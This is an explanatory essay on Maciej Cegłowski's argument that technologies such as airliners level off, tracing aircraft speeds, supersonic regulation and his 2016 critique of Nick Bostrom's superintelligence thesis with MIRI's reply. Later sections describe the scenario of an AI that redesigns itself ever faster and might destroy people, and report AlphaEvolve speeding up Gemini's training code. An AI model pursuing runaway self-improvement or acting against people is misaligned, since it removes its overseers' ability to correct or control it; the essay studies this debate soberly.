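# Maciej Cegłowski's aviation analogy and the argument that AI progress will level off

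## What did Cegłowski argue in 2014?

Maciej Cegłowski is a Warsaw-born American programmer and writer who, according to his résumé, has run the paid bookmarking site Pinboard since 2009. On 9 September 2014 he spoke to web designers at a conference in Washington. He put an expanded version of the talk on his site Idle Words as *Web Design: The First 100 Years* (2014), and it found a wide readership in July 2015.

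Cegłowski argued that computing had reached the point aviation reached around 1970. Airliners had been getting faster for four decades, and then they stopped, although engineers knew how to build faster ones. Other people have since made much the same argument about artificial intelligence, saying that its progress, which has also been rapid, will level off.

### Two curves that start out alike

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per period, so it doubles at regular intervals. A sigmoid, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and flattens towards a ceiling. Here are both, starting from 1 and initially doubling at each step. The sigmoid has a ceiling of 1,000 and follows the formula 1000 / (1 + 999 × 2^−t), where t is the step.

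| Step | Exponential growth | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 |

At step four the columns look almost the same. The inflection point, where growth begins to slow, comes at half the ceiling, just before step ten. After step fourteen the sigmoid is close to a plateau, a long stretch in which a measure that had been rising stays roughly flat.

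Cegłowski told the designers, without using the word sigmoid, that exponential growth produces large numbers very quickly and always runs into physical barriers. His example was a sheet of paper, which nobody has folded fifty times because the stack would reach nearly to the Sun.

### The Boeing engineer

Cegłowski began with the Boeing 747, which he first boarded as a child in 1981, when he and his mother mistook its cabin for a waiting room at JFK airport. He said the 747 was the work of Boeing's B team. The company's best engineers had joined its prestige project, the 2707, a supersonic transport (SST) designed to carry passengers at about 2,900 km/h, almost three times the speed of sound. Boeing meant the 747 as a stopgap until the 2707, which was due to enter service in the 1970s. The 747 would then carry freight, so Boeing gave it a hump to make loading cargo easier.

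Cegłowski then imagined going back to 1965 and offering to show one of those engineers the air travel of 2014. The engineer would expect aircraft to have kept improving as they had during his lifetime. He was born around the time of the first powered flights. In the 1920s, when he was a boy, a Junkers G-24 carried 14 passengers at 170 km/h. The DC-3 of the 1930s flew at 333 km/h, the Stratocruiser of the 1940s at 480, and the Boeing 707 of the 1950s crossed the Atlantic at nearly 1,000. Speeds had risen close to sixfold in about thirty years, doubling every twelve. At that rate, airliners would reach some 30,000 km/h by 2014, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

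This sounds silly now, but Cegłowski had a chart from the period on which transport speed climbs exponentially towards interstellar travel, and Pan Am had a waiting list of over 90,000 names for flights to the Moon. In 2014 the engineer would instead have found the Boeing 787, which flies slower than a 707 and looks the same to most people.

Cegłowski stresses that the technology worked. The Valkyrie, a giant American bomber, flew at three times the speed of sound in the 1960s, and the SR-71 spy plane did so for decades. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic for 25 years. Its Soviet counterpart was too loud and unreliable for passengers, so it carried fruit and vegetables from Central Asia at twice the speed of sound. Astronauts landed on the Moon six times. With this many examples, the argument does not depend on Concorde. The next generation of machines already existed, at least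 as prototypes, and then, in his words, "it all just kind of stopped."

He gives three reasons, which worked as three brakes on speed:

- **Rising cost.** Faster aircraft cost more to design and to operate, because pushing the air out of the way took exotic materials and vast amounts of fuel.
- **Harmful side effects.** Supersonic aircraft make a sonic boom, and the US Air Force spent six months flying over Oklahoma City to convince itself that the noise bothered people. Exhaust from SSTs also damaged the ozone layer.
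- **Speeds that were already good enough.** Very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. Cegłowski had just flown from Switzerland to San Francisco in eleven dull hours for about a thousand dollars, and he thought that was fine.

The third brake matters most, because the effect of the first two depends on how much people still want what the next step offers. An expensive, noisy aircraft is not worth building to save three hours, but it might be well worth building to save three weeks. In Cegłowski's view, the engineers working on faster aircraft were too absorbed in the machines themselves to ask "what are we building this for?"

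This is an argument about demand. In his account, economics limited airliners to speeds far below what physics allowed. That fits poorly with his own remark about exponentials and physical barriers, and the same problem recurs when he turns to computers.

### Carrying it over to computing

Cegłowski's main example is clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, now measured in billions, or gigahertz (GHz). In the 1990s, you would buy a computer and a few months later find one twice as fast at the same price. This stopped around 2005. Intel gave up on a 7 GHz chip that gave off 150 watts of heat, about as much as a toy oven, and began putting several processors, or "cores", on each chip instead. To make old software run faster on the new chips, programmers had to rewrite it to split the work among the cores. Cegłowski said that Moore's law, the observation that the number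 of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, still "technically" held, but no longer in spirit.

Processor clock speeds did stall. The programmer Herb Sutter described the stall as it happened in *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2004), dating its start to the beginning of 2003. He calculated that the earlier trend would have produced a 10 GHz Intel chip by early 2005. Intel's fastest chip ran at about 3.4 GHz, and the company had just abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz one.

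Cegłowski then says that Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, much as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner, but won't. The analogy is weaker here than he suggests. Sutter blamed the stall in clock speeds on heat, power consumption and leaking current, and wrote that Intel's faster laboratory samples needed "hideously impractical" amounts of cooling. Intel had promised a 4 GHz chip and pushed hard for 7 GHz, so it clearly expected people to buy them. The stall therefore looks like a severe case of the first brake and is poor evidence for the third.

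His better evidence for "good enough" is what people bought. They were moving from desktops to laptops and from laptops to phones, each time getting a weaker processor with less memory and storage. People accepted this because the smaller device was adequate for taking pictures, making calls and browsing the web. Consumers could also get 8-terabyte hard drives, but they chose flash memory, which held less and worked faster. They now wanted longer battery life and a better connection, which improve much more slowly than processors once did. He gives less attention to the other two reasons for a slowdown, which are that every doubling of transistors raises production costs and requires a new factory, and that putting everything online has "real and troubling social costs".

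Cegłowski thought the industry had not noticed any of this. It suffered from an "exponential hangover", habits that make sense only while everything keeps doubling. People who expect the next thing to matter as much as everything before it see little reason to look after what already exists. So companies force upgrades on people who are happy with what they have (a quarter of desktops still ran Windows XP, to Microsoft's dismay), and developers write bloated pages in the hope that hardware will catch up. A page on the blogging site Medium, essentially formatted text, took ten seconds to load on his recent computer. Investors want even the smallest businesses to compete with the largest.

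Cegłowski therefore predicted that the Internet of 2060 will look recognizably like the Internet of 2014, "unless we screw it up". He called this prediction shocking, and presented it to his audience of designers as good news because their work might last.

### Where AI comes in

AI appears late in the talk, in one of three competing visions of the web. Cegłowski's favourite is a web that connects "knowledge, people, and cats", that nobody owns and anyone can add to. The prevailing vision in Silicon Valley, he says, is to fix the world by putting sensors and software between people and everything they do. The third vision, which he calls insane, treats the web as a first step towards brain implants, thinking machines and eventually the Singularity, a moment when progress becomes so fast that all present problems vanish. He names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a believer and quotes Elon Musk's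 warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

He says the Singularity rests on the idea of "accelerating returns", which reminds him of the old speed chart that projected interstellar travel by 2010. His argument about AI itself relies on the state of the field at the time, not on the three brakes. He says that the state of the art in simulating intelligence is a worm with 302 neurons, which researchers can get to wiggle on a supercomputer, and that anyone doing serious work in AI will tell you progress is "slow and linear", a description that is now out of date.

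Cegłowski argued in 2014 that AI progress had always been slow and linear, and that the exponential growth then ending was in computer hardware. His account of AI therefore differs from his account of airliners, which improved rapidly before levelling off. Anyone who now argues that AI will level off as airliners did is using the first half of his talk, and has to make the case about AI themselves.

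Cegłowski makes two claims without separating them. The modest one is that no trend is guaranteed to continue. As he writes near the end, "There's no law that says that things are guaranteed to keep getting better." The aircraft example proves this, since one counterexample is enough. His stronger claim is that computing is levelling off now, which the example can't prove because, as the table above suggests, the early part of a curve is little help in predicting where it will bend. That claim needs its own evidence about costs, harms and demand in computing, and a critic should focus on that evidence. The 2060 prediction is harder to criticize, because "recognizably" is vague and the clause about screwing it up allows for many outcomes that would otherwise count against it.

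### The reception, and Lemire's reply

The talk was online for months before it spread. On 21 July 2015 the user jmduke posted *Web Design* (2015) to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it received 988 points and 233 comments. The same day Boing Boing summarised it approvingly in *After a rush, aviation stopped "progressing"*, and on 24 July the article-recommendation site Longform listed it among its picks. Much of the enthusiasm had little to do with aircraft or AI. The first commenter on Hacker News, for example, worked in technical support and was grateful that somebody had noticed how much users resent pointless change.

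In the MetaFilter thread *Exponential Hangover* (2015), one reader objected to the parable because Cegłowski seemed to treat decades of improvement in avionics and safety as insignificant. The objection is fair, since airliners kept improving in other ways after their speed leveled off, and it applies to any talk of a plateau.

Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist in Montreal, gave the most substantial reply, also on 21 July. In *We need to go beyond the web*, he accepted most of Cegłowski's diagnosis. He did his serious work on a 2.2 GHz laptop and could easily have bought a faster one. He also added his own argument about flying. His trip to Europe took seven hours in the air, plus an hour and a half at the airport and half an hour getting there. Doubling the aircraft's speed would cut the total from nine hours to five and a half, but he would not pay a lot more for that. He also noted that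 computing power was still growing, but in the cloud, spread over millions of shared processors.

Cegłowski rejects the idea that "fast enough" means "good enough". He says schools fail a large share of children and bore the clever ones. By 2060, a quarter or more of the population in many countries will be over 65, many of them frail, and Montreal in 2015 did not have electronic medical records. He argues that software is the cheapest tool for such problems, and that people are "not even within a factor of ten" of what they could do with the hardware they already own.

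Lemire is partly arguing with Cegłowski's preferences rather than his forecast, but he has found the weak point in the argument. The third brake holds only until someone thinks of a use for the next step that people badly want. A passenger who can reach any city within a day has most of what an aircraft can offer, but it is much less obvious that people would ever have enough problem-solving.

### Clock speeds and consumer devices since 2014

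Cegłowski was right about clock speed. In March 2024 Intel announced what it called the world's fastest desktop processor, which runs at up to 6.2 GHz. Clock speed had less than doubled in nineteen years, whereas the trend before 2003 implied a doubling about every eighteen months. The chip's rated base power is 150 watts, a figure Cegłowski thought belonged in a toy oven. Intel's next generation was slower, at 5.7 GHz, according to Wccftech's *Rumor Claims Intel Coyote Cove P-Cores For Nova Lake CPUs*.

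But clock speed is only one measure of performance, because chips also get faster by doing more in each cycle. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) tracks how quickly processors run software that uses a single core. That speed rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, about 50% a year, and then roughly fourfold from early 2004 to mid-2011, about 20% a year, so growth slowed but did not level off. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 test results from 2017 to 2024 and fits a rising straight line to them.

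Cegłowski's claim about phones has held up worst. By September 2024, the chip in Apple's standard iPhone nearly matched a top AMD desktop processor in single-core performance, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Apple's A18 delivers solid performance gains, challenges Ryzen 9 9950X*. The iPhone 18 Pro of September 2026 runs at about 4.93 GHz, and early test results in MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Benchmarks Reveal Speed of A20 Pro* (2026) show it is more than 20% faster on one core than the previous year's model. Desktops are still much faster when using all their cores. Digital Citizen's *Apple A20 Pro Hits 4,719 Single Core Score in Early Geekbench Leak* gives multi-core scores of about 28,000 for a leading AMD chip and 12,677 for the phone.

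In March 2026 Apple went further and began selling a $599 laptop with a phone chip from 2024 (MacRumors, *Apple Announces $599 'MacBook Neo' With A18 Pro Chip*, 2026). Cegłowski could cite this as evidence that older hardware is good enough, since Apple is betting that many buyers will accept a two-year-old phone processor. But the bet makes sense only because phone processors kept improving long after 2014, when he already thought them adequate. Users may not notice the improvement, though. One MacRumors reader commented under the iPhone 18 report that a new iPhone never feels faster than the old one.

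## Why did aircraft stop getting faster?

Cegłowski's figures are enough to work out what a forecaster in the late 1950s might have expected. The speeds come from his talk, posted on Idle Words, and the dates are when each aircraft entered service.

| Airliner | In service | Speed (km/h) | Average growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junkers G-24 | 1925 | 170 | – |
| DC-3 | 1936 | 333 | 6.3% |
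| Stratocruiser | 1949 | 480 | 2.9% |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 1,000 | 8.5% |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 900 | −0.2% |

Between 1925 and 1958, aircraft speeds grew by about 5.5% a year. Another 56 years at that rate would have given roughly 20,000 km/h in 2014, fast enough to fly from London to New York in seventeen minutes. The 30,000 km/h mentioned earlier is half as high again because it rounds the growth slightly, to sixfold in thirty years.

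The growth was also less steady than the average implies. Propeller airliners were gaining less than 3% in speed a year by the 1940s, and then the jet engine doubled airliner speeds in one step. Anyone who extended the trend beyond 1958 was assuming that another invention would bring a similar gain soon enough to sustain it.

### Forecasts from the 1960s

In 1961 G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, predicted that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". His *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* plots the top speed of human transport on a logarithmic scale, from running (10 mph) through horses, ships and trains to aeroplanes and rockets. An exponential trend would be a straight line on this scale, but Stine's curve bent upwards because each doubling took less time than the one before. A curve like that reaches infinity on a definite date. In some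 later retellings, the prediction is the speed of light instead. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, dates the essay to May 1961 and calls the forecast deeply flawed, but still recommends reading it.

According to Stine, Air Force researchers drew the curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957, which is when Sputnik flew. He understood that each kind of vehicle sped up and then levelled off at its practical limit, and that the overall curve kept rising only because people invented another kind. He wrote that aeroplane speeds were beginning to flatten at around Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, but he assumed that rockets, and then something nobody had thought of yet, would keep the overall trend going.

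The writer Damien Broderick (1997) objected in *STINE* that the curve joined "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". That is true but not decisive, because a trend can continue through a change of technology, as the rise in airliner speeds did when jets replaced propellers.

Cegłowski's imaginary engineer of 1965 expected speeds to keep climbing, but John Platt, a physicist at the University of Chicago, did not. In *The Step to Man*, Platt (1965) asks how long the acceleration of travel can go on and answers that "it is finished". He knew that companies were designing supersonic airliners and did not predict that they would fail, but he thought they would hardly matter. Jets had already cut a journey around the world from months to less than a day, and cutting it to six hours could never make as much difference again. Cegłowski made the same argument half a century later,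 as his third brake.

Platt applied the same reasoning to computers. He reported that designers could see another factor of 10 or 100 in speed and capacity, but he doubted that even a dramatic improvement would change daily life as much as existing computers already had. He was badly wrong, since computers sped up by far more than a factor of 100 and changed daily life a great deal. In the same article, he used the same "good enough" argument to forecast the future of travel, and that forecast holds up well.

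### The record for the fastest jet

The absolute speed record for aircraft belongs to a spy plane, not an airliner. An SR-71 set it on 28 July 1976 at 3,529.56 km/h, according to This Day in Aviation's *28 July 1976*, and nobody has beaten it in the fifty years since. That was 6% faster than the previous record, which the closely related YF-12 set in 1965 and which The National Interest's *See These Planes?* gives as 2,070 mph (about 3,330 km/h).

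The SR-71's speed record is a record for jets, according to Air University's *SR-71 pilots, crew relive absolute speed record*. Experimental rocket planes had already passed 4,000 mph (6,400 km/h) when Platt wrote in 1965.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about AI forecasts, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the last technology to hold the speed record was the ramjet, which reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and that the economic and regulatory will to build anything better was missing. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on its forward speed to squeeze the incoming air. The official record file, however, lists the SR-71 under turbojets. The slip is understandable, because the SR-71's engines sent some air around the core at high speed, which made them behave partly like ramjets.

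The supposed limit is a bigger problem. The figure of 3,500 km/h is the speed one aircraft designed in the 1960s reached on an official run, and its pilots flew faster on other occasions, so it doesn't establish a ceiling for a whole class of engine. Alexander's point about the lack of will is better supported.

### What it cost to go faster

One reason aircraft stopped getting faster is that flying faster costs more, largely because of drag. Near the speed of sound, air can't move smoothly out of an aircraft's way, so it forms shock waves and drag rises steeply. At Mach 2, Concorde produced about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, while a 747 at its cruising speed produced about seventeen. Concorde therefore needed far more fuel to carry each passenger.

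The shock waves from along the aircraft's length also merge into two jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. This happens for as long as the aircraft flies supersonically, so everyone under the route hears it. In 1964, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, ran tests in Oklahoma City in which Air Force jets produced 1,253 booms. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

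Concorde is the best evidence on demand, because airlines sold tickets for it. It carried its first passengers in 1976, halved the flight time between New York and London, and made its last flight in 2003, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). Manufacturers built twenty, including prototypes, and only fourteen entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. British Airways eventually made money flying them, but only because it did not have to repay the development costs, which the British and French governments had paid and never recovered. Some people would pay a lot to save three or four hours, but far too few to support an industry.

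Governments also paid for most of the other very fast machines of the period. The American government funded most of the work on the Boeing 2707 until Congress stopped the money in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Blake Scholl, who runs a company developing a supersonic airliner, describes Concorde as a Cold War prestige project that never put commercial success first, according to Skift's *New York to London in 3 Hours?*. He has an interest in saying so, since he wants investors to believe a commercial design would do better. But if he is right, part of the earlier growth in speed came from governments that cared little about profit, and it was bound to slow once they lost interest.

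### Did regulation cause the plateau?

In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, and some libertarian writers blame the whole plateau on that ban. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who use aircraft speeds as an example in an article about AI, disagree in a footnote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They point out that the ban doesn't affect the fastest aircraft, which are all military, and that civil jets cruise well below the speed of sound because of fuel efficiency and other considerations.

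The military example is poor evidence of what airlines would have bought without a ban on supersonic flight. Air forces had their own reasons to lose interest in speed, since missiles could reach targets that bombers could not and satellites could take reconnaissance photographs.

The point about fuel is much stronger, because airlines fly slower than the law allows. The FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) puts normal airliner speeds at 550 to 600 mph, while the speed of sound at cruising altitude is about 660 mph. In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound and so been legal everywhere. The airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped the idea and built the 787, the aircraft that disappoints the engineer in Cegłowski's analogy.

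The dates don't fit the libertarian account either. Airliner speeds stopped rising after 1958, and Congress stopped funding the 2707 two years before the ban, though airlines may have seen a ban coming, given the reaction to the tests. The ban also didn't stop Concorde from flying supersonically over the Atlantic, which was probably its best market.

Regulation probably did more to prolong the plateau than to start it. The FAA knowingly restricted speed itself, so a supersonic aircraft that made no audible boom would still have been illegal. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency said in 1973 that it wanted to stop booms and had nothing against speed, but nobody could yet identify an acceptable level of boom. Exceptions were available only for research and testing. Manufacturers also had no settled noise standard for take-off and landing, because the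 FAA withdrew its 1990 proposal in 1994. A company that spent billions on a quiet supersonic airliner would have had no assurance that it could sell the aircraft. The FAA now calls the blanket ban "an unnecessary restraint on the growth of the U.S. aviation sector".

### What improved instead

Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. New jets burned roughly 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre in 2014 than in the late 1960s. From the late 1970s, inflation-adjusted domestic fares in the United States fell by well over a third. The largest gain was in safety. A passenger's risk of being killed on a flight fell almost fortyfold, from about 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

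After aircraft companies stopped trying to make planes faster, they made flights cheaper and safer, and this changed more people's lives than Concorde did.

### The supersonic revival

In June 2025 President Trump's order *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* directed the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The FAA did not announce its proposed replacement until 30 June 2026, although Skift described the order as the end of the ban. The agency plans a second rule on noise at take-off and landing, and hopes to finish both by mid-2027. Congress was also considering a bill on the subject, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

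The proposal would limit noise instead of speed. An aircraft could fly supersonically over land if its boom raised the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by nearly 2. One way to meet the limit is called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so in the right weather the shock waves from a high aircraft flying only slightly faster than sound bend back upwards before they reach the ground. Scholl's company, Boom Supersonic, demonstrated this with a small test aircraft on 10 February 2025.

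NASA is trying to soften the sonic boom by changing the aircraft's shape. *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft* (Rowe, 2026) reports that NASA's experimental X-59 should produce only a quiet "sonic thump". NASA plans to fly it and study how communities respond. The proposed rule would not yet allow airliners to use this method if their booms exceeded the limit, because the FAA wants more research first.

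Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. Boom Supersonic's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 130 orders and pre-orders. These may not become purchases, since more than a dozen airlines once held options on Concorde and almost all of them gave them up. Scott Kirby, chief executive of United, one of Overture's first customers, said in October 2026 that the aircraft would miss its 2029 target, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

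In November Boom ran the core of its new engine for the first time, according to Aviation Week's *Boom Fires Up First Superpower Engine Core Prototype* (2026). The core is meant for Boom's Overture airliner and for gas turbines that will power AI data centres. Kardoudi (2026), in *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, notes that the data centres come first. Boom has $1.2 billion in turbine orders, and Scholl told a conference that the profits would pay for the airliner, according to Aerospace America. Others see the turbines as a sign that the airliner is in doubt, as in the Ars Technica report summarised in Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026). Both views could be right, because the turbine orders help fund the engine but come from customers who want electricity.

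Once the ban ends, its effect should become clearer. The travel blog View from the Wing argues that the hardest problems will remain, among them certification, airport noise, and finding enough routes where people will pay extra for speed. If airlines still don't buy supersonic aircraft when they can legally fly them over land, cost and weak demand were the main obstacles. Strong sales of Overture would give the ban's critics a much better case.

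Even a successful Overture would be slower than Concorde was in 1976. Boom Supersonic says it would fly at Mach 1.7, or about 1,800 km/h, which is twice as fast as today's airliners, but only 50% faster than them when it has to avoid making a sonic boom. If airliner speeds had kept growing at their 1925 to 1958 rate, they would reach about 48,000 km/h in 2030, which is above Earth's escape velocity.

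## How does the 2016 talk on superintelligence relate to the analogy?

Cegłowski returned to AI on 29 October 2016 in a talk at Web Camp Zagreb, which he posted on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). Its subtitle, "The Idea That Eats Smart People", refers to an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people may one day build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, which could improve itself very quickly and might then destroy them.

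Cegłowski does not use the aviation argument in this talk. He never says that AI will level off because the next step costs too much or because people already have all the AI they need. He gives new reasons for doubt, some of which are hard to combine with the old ones.

### Six premises

According to Cegłowski, Bostrom's case needs six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain works by ordinary physics, so electronics could in principle copy it.
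3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and some may be far smarter than ours.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. Whatever an AI's goals are, it will want to improve itself.

If all six premises hold, an AI that reaches human level will redesign itself faster and faster until it hits some natural limit. Matthew Gray thought this a good summary in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, his January 2017 reply for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. But he corrected the sixth premise, because Bostrom says only that self-improvement, if feasible, would help with many goals.

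Cegłowski illustrates the third premise with speed. Before industrialization, people might have thought nothing could outrun a cheetah. Evolution could never have produced a motorcycle directly, but it produced people, who built one. In 2014 he had used speed to show that progress can stop well below what physics allows, but here he uses it to show that an apparent limit may apply only to the methods tried so far.

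The fourth premise is the one most closely related to the aviation talk. Cegłowski says that computers could keep doubling in power for decades before reaching a fundamental physical limit, "rather than an economic or political limit to Moore's Law". Aircraft stopped getting faster because of economic and political limits. He does not dispute the premise, because it requires only that faster hardware be possible in principle, but he could have objected that the computers Bostrom needs might never be built, as the Boeing 2707 never was.

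### Judging the argument or the people

Cegłowski argues against Bostrom's case from both the inside view, which means judging a claim by its detailed arguments, and the outside view, which usually means judging it by how similar claims have turned out. To illustrate the difference, he imagines visitors in funny robes who make an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming. If you took the inside view, you would join them, but if you took the outside view, you would conclude from everything you know about people in robes that they are a cult.

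The aircraft analogy is a typical outside-view argument because it compares one technological trend with another. In the 2016 talk, Cegłowski mostly looks at the people who believe in superintelligence. He finds them grandiose and megalomaniac, and he thinks the Singularity is a religion whose followers plan to build their own God. He had already complained on Idle Words in 2014 that such beliefs encourage "messianic thinking". He also thinks these beliefs distract the industry from present harms, such as microphones in people's homes that collect data for training neural networks.

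Gray replies that you can use this kind of argument against any unusual view, including correct ones. He writes that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because of that record, instead of looking at physics and engineering, lost their money.

Gray's example is fair, but it is the one bet that the sceptics lost. On 8 December 1903, a government-funded flying machine built by Samuel Langley, one of America's best-known scientists, fell into the Potomac for the second time. The Wrights flew nine days later. Betting on human error had worked for centuries, but people could not tell from that record when it would stop working.

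Cegłowski's first talk exposed a problem with betting on physics and engineering, which in 1965 would have meant betting on the 2707. You can use physics to work out which aircraft could fly, but you also need to know whether anyone will pay for them. Gray's case does include economics, since one of the five propositions he says his view depends on is that there are strong economic incentives to build autonomous AI agents.

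### Is intelligence a quantity?

Cegłowski's first inside-view objection, the "argument from wooly definitions", is that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, command of language or several other things. He doubts that intelligence is like CPU speed in the sense that a smarter mind can imitate a less smart one. Without a definition, he says, we don't know whether intelligence is a quantity anyone can maximize. He adds that human intelligence might be a trade-off, and that a much smarter being might spend its time in despair or contemplation.

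The trade-off is the closest parallel in the 2016 talk to the factors that limited aircraft speed, since a faster aircraft also gives something up. But the rest of the objection undermines any use of the aviation analogy for AI. We can say that airliner speeds levelled off because we can measure speed, for example in kilometres per hour. If intelligence has no such measure, we can't plot it levelling off or climbing towards superintelligence.

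Vinding (2018) makes a similar complaint in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He calls most talk of superintelligence conceptually confused, although he shares the aim of reducing suffering with some of the people he criticizes.

Gray takes the objection to be that Bostrom changes the meaning of a term halfway through his argument. Gray knows of no case where Bostrom does this, but Cegłowski had not quite accused Bostrom of it. Gray's better answer is that Bostrom's argument does not need the word "intelligence". Some abilities, such as working memory, help with almost every mental task. The human brain evolved without any need for submarines or particle accelerators, yet its general abilities let people build both. Bostrom's argument also does not require intelligence to increase without limit. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to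 another critic, points out that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees although human power is limited.

Gray has the stronger argument in this exchange, because you can check whether a machine has proved a theorem or broken into a computer without first agreeing on what intelligence is. But without an agreed definition, we can't be very confident about where a general scale of intelligence would end.

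### Can an AI improve itself?

In his "argument from actual AI", Cegłowski said that recent successes came from training relatively simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. The trained networks were opaque, and he saw no way to keep tweaking them "short of retraining on even more data". His "argument from brain surgery" makes a similar point. He said he could not become the best neurosurgeon in history by repeatedly operating on the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, because brains are too interconnected for him to isolate that part. Artificial brains may be too.

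Cegłowski described the methods of 2016 well but underestimated how much progress they would produce. Companies spent the next decade scaling them with more data, more computing power and larger models, and this led to most of the progress he had thought unlikely. Gray also missed this, or at least didn't emphasize it. He conceded that Cegłowski might be right about the methods of the time, but answered that researchers should start on safety early even if smarter-than-human AI was far off.

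Gray replied to the brain surgery argument that self-modification is one of the obvious ways an AI might differ from a person. An AI that discovers a faster way to do the arithmetic inside a neural network can patch itself and restart, whereas a human who discovers a better design for neurons can't install it.

Something close to this has since happened. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Gemini models, had sped up one important piece of Gemini's training software by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve improved ordinary code that engineers can test and replace, rather than the connections inside the model. The comparison with brains leaves out this part of the system.

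So the claim that an AI has no part of itself it can work on is wrong. But 1% is a small saving, and people decided what AlphaEvolve should work on and whether to use the result. Gray's case requires much more. He wrote that he would be far more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he himself stopped believing self-improvement could produce a feedback loop with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years", and no lab has reported one that fast.

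### Does an AI need a childhood?

Cegłowski also argued that intelligent creatures start out helpless and need years of contact with the world. The first AI would have only humans to learn from, so it would have to develop at a human pace. Smarter animals have longer childhoods, so people might have to babysit an AI for decades.

Gray replied that machines can gain experience in parallel. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years has 100,000 consultations. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on one year of NHS records would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice.

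His other example underestimates how much AlphaGo trained. He guessed that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had played about as many training games as Lee. DeepMind used some 30 million games that the program played against itself just to train the part that judges positions. A person who played ten games a day for 25 years would play about 90,000. AlphaGo therefore needed far more experience than a person, which gives some support to Cegłowski's view that learning takes a lot of exposure. But it didn't need years to get that experience, because it could play so quickly.

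Language models learn in much the same way, from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. The argument from childhood has failed as a general reason to expect that AI will need decades of babysitting, though it still applies where learning has to wait for events in the physical world, such as patients' responses to a drug.

### "Slow and linear"

Cegłowski made his boldest claims about the state of AI in 2014, when he said that progress was slow and linear and that the simulated worm was the state of the art. Brain simulation was a poor measure of AI even then, because the systems that succeeded do not simulate brains. It has also advanced since, and in 2024 neuroscientists published a simplified computer model of an entire fruit fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons.

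"Slow" is no longer a defensible description. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by setting each of its *n* variables to true or false. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst cases always take exponential time, but Cook (2026) announced its refutation with the title *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. An internal Claude model at Anthropic found a faster method on 16 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model produced 14 million tokens of output, perhaps ten million words, and found the core algorithm without human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

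It is harder to say whether progress has been linear, because that depends on what you measure. Striking results can come very close together, but a few of them can't settle the question. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Claude improved a related result instead. That was in August, and by 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a proof that he found with the help of AI. Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, praises his note for sounding like a person wrote it. The two attempts were only three months apart, though they aren't directly comparable because Alpöge contributed to the second.

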